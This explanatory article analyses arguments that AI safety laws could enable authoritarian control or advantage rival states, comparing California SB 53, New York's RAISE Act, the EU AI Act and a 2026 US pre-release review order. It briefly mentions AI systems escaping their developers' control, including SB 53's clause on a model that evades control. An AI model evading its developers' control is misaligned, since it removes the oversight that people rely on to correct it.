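# AI regulation, authoritarian control and the advantage of rival states

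## The argument and the background it needs

AI regulation is the set of laws, executive orders and official agreements that govern how companies build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2023, much of the debate over it has concerned severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems that escape their developers' control. Opponents of laws against these harms make two main objections. The control claim is that such laws would give officials tools that a government could use for authoritarian ends. The rivalry claim is that regulating AI at home gives an advantage to rival governments, especially China's.

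Both objections come down to a fear of a stronger authoritarian state, but they concern different states. The control claim is mostly about authoritarian drift, a gradual move towards rule that courts, legislatures, the press and voters can no longer check. The two objections can also conflict, because someone who takes the rivalry claim very seriously may end up wanting the government to direct its AI companies against China, which is close to the danger described in the control claim.

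A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Officials cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, which makes it hard to regulate. Many critics of regulators see this as a safeguard against government control.

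### The control claim

Spelled out, the control claim has four premises:

1. The law grants officials discretion, for instance to decide which models are dangerous.
2. That discretion reaches something valuable, such as a company's right to sell its product, what a model tells its users, or access to chips.
3. A later leader wants to abuse it.
4. Courts and legislatures fail to stop the abuse.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each has a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6 percent; at 80 percent each, it is about 41 percent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that moderate disagreement about each premise can produce large disagreement about the whole argument. The premise about a later leader is probably the least worth disputing, because a statute can outlast many governments, and it would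 be surprising if none of them wanted to punish a critic or favour a friend over thirty years. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much discretion the law grants and how well the checks work.

Different evidence bears on each premise. For discretion, the evidence is whether statutes define phrases like "catastrophic risk" by a number of deaths or dollars, or leave the meaning to an agency. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written an essay on how broadly such phrases might be interpreted. For reach, the evidence is what reviewers, content rules and chip monitoring affect in practice. For the will to abuse, it is how governments have treated AI companies under any law. For the checks, it is court rulings and repeals.

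Even a complete chain does not show how much an AI law raises the chance of abuse compared with having no such law. In early 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, after Anthropic sought guarantees that its AI would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). The government did not need an AI safety statute to do this. If officials can already coerce an AI company this way, a new law may add little to their power, though it could give them another option if a court blocked this one.

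### The rivalry claim

The rivalry claim also has four premises:

1. Rules cost AI companies time or money.
2. The cost reduces the country's lead.
3. Rivals do not bear a like cost.
4. The lost lead changes who holds power.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the commercial half of this argument to senators in May 2025. He said that if American companies could not move quickly, people would use a better product from a competitor "not stymied in the same way" (Tech Brew, 2025). His argument was about market share, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already linked AI competition to political power. In Fortune (2023), Andreessen described China as wanting to use AI for authoritarian control at home and to export it, pitching it to presidents and prime ministers as equipment that would help them control their populations.

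The argument depends on how long regulation delays a country's developers, how large their lead is, and what delays their rivals face. A three-month delay matters a great deal to a country with a four-month lead and very little to one with a three-year lead, and it cancels out if the rival's companies wait three months for their own censors. Useful evidence on the early premises therefore includes compliance costs, release delays, the gap between American and Chinese models, and the burdens China places on its own developers. The premise about power is harder to test because it requires some account of what a government can do with a model that is several months better, and for how long.

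Critics challenge different steps in the argument. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that some safety policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. They want governments to avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate competently later, though someone who holds the control claim would worry about that capacity itself. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, challenges the last step. He calls the belief that dismantling oversight will bring security through AI dominance the "Regulation Sacrifice", and objects that a race without safeguards puts all the racers in shared danger. He accepts that AI raises real national security problems but disputes that a lead gained by dropping safeguards would solve them.

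### The kinds of AI rule

"AI regulation" covers measures that give officials very different powers, and critics of one kind of measure often cite the dangers of another. The measures below are ordered roughly by how much power they give officials, from least to most.

A **transparency rule** requires a developer to publish its safety plans or report incidents. Officials can punish a developer that fails to publish or that lies, but they cannot stop a release.

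**Mandatory testing** requires a developer to have its models tested by its own staff, outside auditors or a government agency. Officials get a say in which tests count and may see models before release. The company still decides whether to release a model, unless the law makes passing the tests a condition of release, which is a form of licensing.

**Licensing** means that nobody may train or release a model of a certain kind without official permission. An official who can refuse permission can also delay it, or ask for something in return. A scheme that is voluntary on paper is de facto licensing if companies cannot in practice refuse to take part. It is an open question whether the United States has reached that point. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before one release (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during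 talks with U.S*). Two months later he called the administration's voluntary review of the company's Astra model a "productive process" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

**Content rules** are legal or contractual requirements on what an AI system may or must say. A narrow rule, such as a ban on instructions for nerve gas, gives an official less power than a licence does, but a broad rule gives more because it lets the official influence what millions of people read without blocking any company.

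**Compute monitoring** lets officials see who holds large numbers of chips or runs large training jobs. It can range from light measures, such as cloud providers reporting use above a compute threshold, to heavy ones, such as surveillance features inside the chips. It covers even people who never applied for a licence or released a product.

Under **state ownership**, there is no independent company that can refuse the government. The rivalry claim can also lead to state ownership. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute remarked that nationalising the AI laboratories might become a strategy if a government convinced itself that it had to beat its rivals.

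### From world government to AI licences

Much of the control claim is older than any law on AI. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. He argued that their weak point is succession, since sooner or later a sceptic rises to the top of the party. Free and prosperous countries make this more likely because they give the party's elite a comparison with their own country. A regime can cut itself off from the comparison, but then it stagnates and falls behind. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no neighbours to fall behind. Caplan had already called movement towards world government the great political danger in a preview on Econlib (2005).

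The chapter's link to regulation is Caplan's remark that the risk of totalitarianism rises when large movements accept that the world faces a grave danger which only great sacrifices can avert. Efforts to prevent other catastrophes may therefore make totalitarianism more likely. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall and 25 percent if it fell to one. His estimates for genetic screening more directly concern regulation. Assuming screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he put the chance at 3 percent if parents stayed free to choose and 10 percent under extensive government regulation.

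These are guesses, as Caplan said, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. He also conceded that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. In a footnote to the chapter, he disputed a version of the rivalry claim. Bostrom had suggested to him that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest, but Caplan thought it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough long enough to do so.

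Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, came at the same trade-off from the other side. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one may be black: a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

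- States have limited capacity for preventive policing.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance.
- People and states have diverse motives, and a few of them would cause mass destruction even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom argues that if such a technology were cheap and easy to use, deterrence would fail and the only protection would be surveillance close enough to catch every plotter. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review it. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or under 1 percent of world output. Global governance would also be needed, because one state that declined to watch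 its citizens could endanger all the others.

Bostrom argues that the reason for surveillance and global governance is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question. He warns that the same tools could shield despots from rebellion or let a captured world government end political progress permanently, and he offers no judgment on the overall balance. Readers have often mistaken this for a proposal. A commenter made much the same correction under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum.

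In 2023 the argument moved from world government to actual proposals for AI law. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) criticised a white paper that recommended standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Jeremy Howard argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse, he reasoned, is to keep people away from the model itself and give them a restricted service. The few with full access would then hold far more power than everyone else, and others would try to steal the model or train their own. Since many ordinary machines can train a model together over the internet, stopping them would mean monitoring personal computers. He wrote that a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He worried at least as much about the companies,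 which he thought might outgrow any state, and he preferred rules on high-risk uses and on disclosure.

*AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (Togelius, 2023) gives another reason to expect that regulation would leave officials with discretion. Researchers can reach the same capability by many technical routes, so if a law bans one method they will switch to another, and an effective law would need a definition that officials keep revising. Togelius and Howard both assume that a rule must catch nearly everyone to be worth having. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would not require monitoring anyone's laptop, and it might still be useful if the worst dangers appear first in those runs.

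Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments' incentives lead them to neglect harms beyond their borders and the next election, compete violently with one another, and favour small, well-organised groups. His main precedent was nuclear technology, where states held back civilian power while racing to build weapons. He also cited the US National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 victory for environmentalists that, by his account, now hinders solar and wind farms more than oil and gas. David Mathers replied that a government can regulate private AI and still build military AI, or do neither, so militarisation is no reason to leave companies unregulated. Another commenter, tlevin, objected that Tabarrok had shown at most that governments regulate badly by default, and offered the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol as counterexamples.

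The sharpest exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, answered Tabarrok that advocates of regulation know how often it misfires but want it anyway, because they think an unregulated race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, is worse. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal, at the bottom of the scale of official power, was a transparency rule requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. His maximal proposal, at the top of the scale, was a single AGI project under the United Nations, with member states voting on each major training run.

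Richard Ngo, another participant, thought the disagreement depended mainly on how likely people considered disaster to be. He argued that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 80 percent will accept measures that someone who puts it at 10 percent would see as carrying a significant risk of causing one, through totalitarianism or official incompetence. Kokotajlo agreed that capture by industry was a serious danger, but he thought some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under a totalitarian government, supported a pause partly because he expected AGI itself to raise that risk. The control claim alone does not address this concern, so anyone defending it has to compare the risk of tyranny from the law with the risk from the technology.

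### Andreessen's meetings and Thiel's lectures

The best-known evidence for the control claim is an anecdote. In November 2024 Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials at White House meetings that spring had described "full government control" of AI through a small number of large companies, as quoted by Legal Insurrection (2024). In a longer version, which Mind Matters reproduces, senior staff say that AI would belong to two or three companies under direct regulation and that there would be no start-ups. Andreessen said the meetings left him "very scared" and helped decide his endorsement of Donald Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

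Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* records that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz said they had met senior officials, including the chief of staff and the national security adviser. When an interviewer put the claim to Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, he did not directly confirm or deny it. Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the favoured few, disputed the description and denied having heard of such a plan from the administration, TechCrunch reported. The account therefore rests on the memory of people who have a side in the matter. Taken at face value, it is evidence that some officials wanted control, but not that Congress would have granted it or the courts allowed it. The plan was supposed to continue in a second Biden term, which never came.

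Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, gave the argument its strangest form in four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. The political part doesn't depend on scripture, and he put it most clearly in an October 2024 conversation with the Hoover Institution. He argues that people frightened of nuclear war, pandemics or AI will accept a global authority. To stop dangerous AI, that authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Because it would govern the whole world, nothing outside it could check it, and nobody could leave. Thiel adds that people overlook this danger because world government is presented as the cure for all the others. His argument is close to Caplan's and includes a premise about enforcement that Howard and Togelius share.

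In Thiel's theology, the Antichrist comes to power by talking about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In the recordings described in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel names Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want world government to stop science. This misrepresents Bostrom, who presents surveillance and global governance as what would make it safe for science to continue. The theology also helps to explain why Thiel ranks world government above the catastrophes it is meant to prevent, since in the biblical accounts the Antichrist arrives first. His only secular reason for the ranking is that nobody else worries about world government. That is a reason to look into the danger, but it may still turn out to be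 small.

Caplan and Thiel fear world government because people could not leave it or compare it with other governments. Neither problem arises when one country or American state passes a law and its neighbours do not. A critic who applies their argument to national AI laws has to show that those laws lead to global ones, or that a single government could do enough damage alone.

### Who has money at stake

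*Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that Andreessen's venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, manages $90 billion, advises the Trump White House on AI and favours minimal regulation. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, which also disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in the outlet. Thiel has backed dozens of AI companies. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Palantir sells surveillance technology to governments.

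Supporters of regulation also have interests, because a rule that a large company can afford to follow may keep a small one out. Howard pointed out that many of the people who wrote the white paper on frontier regulation had ties to OpenAI or Google. Start-ups have accused OpenAI of seeking barriers against them. Altman replied, in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, that he wanted rules only for new and untested work at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" built on fearmongering, and that the investor Reid Hoffman, who defended the company, is a partner in a firm that holds a stake in it. In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Sacks revived Andreessen's story and said that the Biden officials behind the alleged plan now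 worked for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

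## How broad definitions of AI risk can be stretched

The argument that AI regulation can enable authoritarian control starts with official discretion, which usually comes from open-ended terms in a law. Legislators who want to guard against dangers nobody has yet seen tend to write "unreasonable" or "systemic", because a closed list would soon be out of date. Somebody then has to decide what the term covers. Suppose an official applies it to something the legislature never discussed and tells a company to change its product or face a fine. The company could sue, but a case may take years, so it may make the change instead, and then no judge rules on the official's interpretation. The next official follows that interpretation, companies write it into their compliance manuals, and after a while people treat it as what the law means.

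How readily a company gives in depends heavily on the maximum fine. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €40 billion and its lawyers put its chance of beating the official in court at 80 percent. If the fine can reach 3 percent of turnover, the developer has a 20 percent chance of losing up to €1.2 billion, so its expected loss from fighting could be €240 million before legal fees. Accepting a change that costs €50 million would then be sensible, even though the official is probably wrong. If the fine cannot exceed €1 million, the expected loss is at most €200,000, and the developer can afford to fight almost any demand. These two ceilings are close to those in the EU and California, respectively.

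### Patel's argument

In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI safety terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" "can mean whatever the government wants them to mean". In his examples, if a model tells users that the administration's tariff policy is misguided, officials could call it deceptive and manipulative and forbid its release. If a model refuses to help with mass surveillance, they could call it a threat to national security. If a company trains a model to have its own sense of right and wrong, so that it would refuse to help prosecute political enemies, they could call that an autonomy risk.

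Patel expects AIs to make up 99 percent of the workforce in the military, the government and the private sector within 20 years. He therefore thinks an AI regulator would hold power over the thing a government most wants to control. He notes that the Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic with two statutes unrelated to AI, one meant to keep Huawei parts out of military hardware and one from the Korean War. He asks why anyone would give officials who stretch laws like these a law designed for controlling AI. The threats are good evidence that officials are willing to stretch a law, but weaker evidence that an AI statute would let them, because that depends on how the legislature words it.

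He calls Anthropic naive for urging regulation and for opposing moratoriums on state AI laws. Anthropic proposed its own legislation in 2026 and has written that the right model for the most advanced systems may be closer to nuclear or financial regulation than to today's approach to software.

Patel concedes that AI companies face a collective action problem, because safety work takes time and money that competitors may not spend, and that a law could help. He also thinks governments will never leave AI entirely alone. But he says, "I honestly don't know how to design a regulatory architecture for AI" that would not tempt a government to seize control of it.

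Patel would accept a ban on "specific destructive end uses", such as cyberattacks, that would be just as unacceptable if a human carried them out. He also wants laws on how the government may use AI, above all for surveillance, which he expects to become very cheap. He compares AI to the industrial revolution, which produced chemical weapons and aerial bombardment. Free societies regulated those weapons without taking over the factories. As Patel acknowledges, the analogy depends on there being many competing AI companies. If one company alone could build robot armies, he would not want it to stay in private hands.

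### How "relevant" came to cover phone records

Patel gives one historical example of the government stretching a word. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the 2001 counter-terrorism law, let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, arguing that all of them were relevant because some might prove useful in a future investigation. Patel uses this example to explain why Anthropic should not rely on the Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is already illegal, but it applies equally to his complaint about AI terms.

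The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side, first authorised the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 in May 2006 and renewed it about every 90 days. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders. In an opinion that August, Judge Claire Eagan of the surveillance court noted that no phone company had ever challenged such an order.

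In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and called such an expansive concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under the section and required the government to search by a specific term, such as one identifying a person or an account. The collection stopped at the end of November 2015, nine and a half years after the first order.

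The checks did work, but only after a leak. For seven years, the reading was settled law that almost nobody knew about. How far this applies to AI is debatable. A phone company that handed over its customers' records lost little, whereas an AI developer told to change its model would bear the cost and so has more reason to sue. A demand to withdraw a famous product would also be hard to keep secret, though a quiet request to adjust one would be easier to hide. The most important difference from some of the AI laws is that no number limited what "relevant" could mean.

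### Fifty people or a billion dollars

"Catastrophic risk", the first term on Patel's list, already had a legal definition when he wrote. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), it means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

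- given "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user"

California's legislators narrowed the definition further by excluding information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share prices.

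The act's definition can still be stretched somewhat, because it sets numerical thresholds for how severe the harm must be but not for how likely. An official could call a one-in-a-thousand chance of an engineered plague "material", and a developer could disagree. The legislature also told courts to construe the act liberally.

The danger is limited because an official gains little by stretching the term. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish their risk assessments with each new model. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which must be sought in court and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Nobody can block a release. The provision a hostile attorney general could most easily abuse is probably the ban on "materially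 false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, since an official who disagrees with a company's claim that its model is safe could take the company to court. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, though "reasonable" is also open to interpretation.

The clause in SB 53 closest to Patel's "autonomy risk" is the one about evading control. A model that refuses a government user's order because its developer trained it to refuse is hardly out of the developer's control, even if the refusal might seem to fit the clause. The refusal would also have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in property, which is just conceivable on a battlefield but much less so when the model has refused to read private messages. SB 53 mentions "national security", also on Patel's list, only as a reason to keep information confidential.

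New York reached almost the same definition by weakening a stronger law. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. Under the signed version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, and fines ran to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act set a threshold for "critical harm", 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, but none for "unreasonable", even though whether a model could be released depended on that word. This undefined standard is much closer to what Patel fears than anything in California's law.

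The version that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), does not ban release or provide for injunctions, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's officials will have more discretion than California's in two respects. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which must contain whatever information a new state office requires. The office can also write rules that add reporting and publication duties. A determined official could make the form long and intrusive. But the act falls some way short of licensing, because it gives the office no express power to reject a filing from a company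 it dislikes, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's legislators chose a much wider term, "systemic risk", with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act, describes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on anything from public health and fundamental rights to "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

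The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold to help determine which models its rules cover. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be highly capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative and change the threshold through secondary legislation.

In finance, "systemic risk" means a cascade of failures among connected institutions, as in the mortgage crisis of 2008. Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that legislators widened the term for AI to include harms that arise from a model's interaction with society, such as the erosion of democratic processes, and ended up with a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". Carey still thinks regulation is essential, and one of his main complaints is that the Act leaves companies to decide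 much of what the risk consists of. This complaint is compatible with Patel's worry, because a company that has defined a vague term for itself has nothing firm to point to when an official later defines it differently.

The Commission's powers are also far stronger. Under Article 93, it may request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer fails to comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

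These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, in a year when the EU amended other parts of the Act. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice". It is sensible for a regulator to talk to companies before fining them, but in these dialogues a company might accept a doubtful reading of the Act without any court hearing of it.

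| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model in | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25; the Commission can add others |
| Size of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same | No figure |
| Power over releases | None | None, but developers must file a disclosure statement | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
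| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Could a law reach a model that criticises tariffs?

Patel's tariff example is a useful test because it involves only speech. Suppose a leading model tells millions of users that new tariffs raise prices and should be repealed, and an official wants to stop it from saying so.

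Under California's SB 53, the official's case fails because the model has done nothing on the law's list of required conduct. Criticising tariffs does not help anyone with a weapon, a cyberattack or a listed crime, and it does not involve the model evading anyone's control. A broad reading of "material" does not change that. Even without the list, the official would struggle to show harm. The legislature excluded losses in share value, so the official cannot blame the model for a stock market fall. The exclusion for public information also applies, because the same criticism appears in any newspaper. These obstacles arise before any constitutional defence of free speech. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so a president who resents criticism of federal tariffs cannot use it.

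New York's act uses the same words, so it does not cover the model either. At most, an official there could try to use the rulemaking power, perhaps to require developers to publish how their models discuss economic policy, and such a rule would have to serve the act's purpose of safety and transparency. The version signed in December 2025 was broader, since it covered damage to "rights in money or property" and any serious enough crime in the state's penal law. That version would not have covered the model either, because criticising a tariff is not a crime.

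In the EU, the official could cite more legal text. The Commission runs EU trade policy and enforces these parts of the AI Act, so it would be interpreting the definition when its own policy was criticized. It could point to the definition's reference to "negative effects" on "the society as a whole", and to Recital 110, part of the preamble that guides how people read the Act. The recital's examples of systemic risk include effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security" and the spread of "false" content. A model that persuades millions of people of something untrue about tariffs might fall under several of these.

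The Code of Practice, which its chairs describe on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary way for developers to comply, provides further support. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "harmful manipulation" among the four risks that developers following the Code must always assess. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code's other examples include harm to democratic processes. These are about as close as European rules come to Patel's "mass persuasion risk".

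The developer's best answer is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Cheap models and economists can also criticise a tariff, so that risk does not qualify. The Commission might reply that unusual skill at persuasion is specific to the most advanced models, but it would need evidence of that skill, not just of the model's disagreement with the policy. To demand mitigation, it would also need an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern", although the provision on restricting or recalling a model does not contain that phrase. The EU's charter also protects freedom of expression, and one of the Act's purposes is to protect fundamental rights.

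The Act separately bans certain manipulative techniques, but that ban would not help the Commission much against a model that openly gives its reasons for opposing a tariff. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds that the ban applies even where nobody intends to manipulate, but that the threshold is high and some of its elements are highly subjective.

The Commission would probably lose such a case, but there might never be one. A developer would spend almost nothing to make its model more evasive about tariffs, and users would hardly notice. If somebody raised the subject in a compliance dialogue, a developer facing a possible fine of a billion euros would have little reason to refuse. Speech is the easiest thing for a company to give up, so this kind of pressure could work under the EU's definition even though an outright ban on the model would probably fail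 in court.

### What precision costs

Numbers and closed lists can protect against abuse, but legislators do not always use them because they go out of date. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make this case against compute thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They point out that a few months after legislators proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in an earlier California bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also show that "training compute" is inexact, because it is unclear whether it should include the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart.

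Letting a regulator update the definition solves part of this problem but restores the discretion that the numerical threshold was meant to remove. Togelius's worry about definitions that officials keep revising applies here. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether "frontier model" still describes the right models, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold itself. California's method is slower and harder to abuse. The review also does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so an official who wants to broaden its meaning must persuade the legislature or a court.

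Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies based on criteria such as how much they spend on AI research. This might age better than a compute threshold. It would do little to address Patel's concern, because defining which companies a law covers does not specify what officials may demand of them.

Patel would prefer to ban harmful uses of AI, but this has problems too. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so, because everyone who uses AI has to comply. Patel's proposal is narrower than the laws they have in mind, since he would ban only acts that are already wrong when people do them. But if someone uses AI to start a pandemic, punishing them afterwards is too late, and if a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no user to punish.

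A ban on specific uses of AI also needs definitions. Patel wants a law against the government using AI for mass surveillance, yet he says in the same essay that no government will ever call its own actions mass surveillance. The law would have to define the term tightly enough that officials could not avoid it by calling their surveillance something else. California's legislators faced the same problem with "catastrophic risk".

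## Government review before a model is released

An official can delay a launch just by waiting, but eventually has to persuade a court in order to fine a company. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion a month for five months, until a competitor releases something better. A 30-day delay would cost the developer about $1 billion, a fifth of the model's expected earnings, and a 90-day delay would cost three-fifths. If a reviewer hints that a $50 million change would speed up the review, the developer will probably make it, because a court ruling that takes a year would come too late to help.

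This leverage comes mostly from being able to treat companies differently. If every developer has to wait 30 days, their competitors' models are delayed too, so the wait hurts each of them much less. An official who can hold back one company while its rival goes ahead can ask for a great deal. The official may ask for safety measures, such as better protection against hackers, but could also ask for a say in which customers get the model first or in the model's answers about the president.

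Between May and August 2026, the US government built a system for reviewing models before release, without any new law from Congress.

### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the White House began planning a response. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. The Commerce Department had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. One White House economic adviser went further, comparing the planned review to the years of testing that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a repost of a POLITICO report, said that other aides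 played this down the next day. A senior official said that "one or two people" were enthusiastic about regulation.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order's first version, under which developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Trump was to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead.

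Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to a recent three-month span in which companies released six models. At that rate, a 90-day review window would leave about six models under review at any time, compared with two for a 30-day window. An understaffed office would also have to decide which of the six to examine first, which would give it some further power over the companies.

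Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identified two notable changes: the window had shrunk to 30 days, and the agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up the review in three steps. The NSA runs a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then ask whether their model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days. Finally, developers may work with officials to select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can fix weaknesses in their own systems.

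The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on model review authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no right that anybody can enforce in court, so a company could not sue an official for ignoring the disclaimer.

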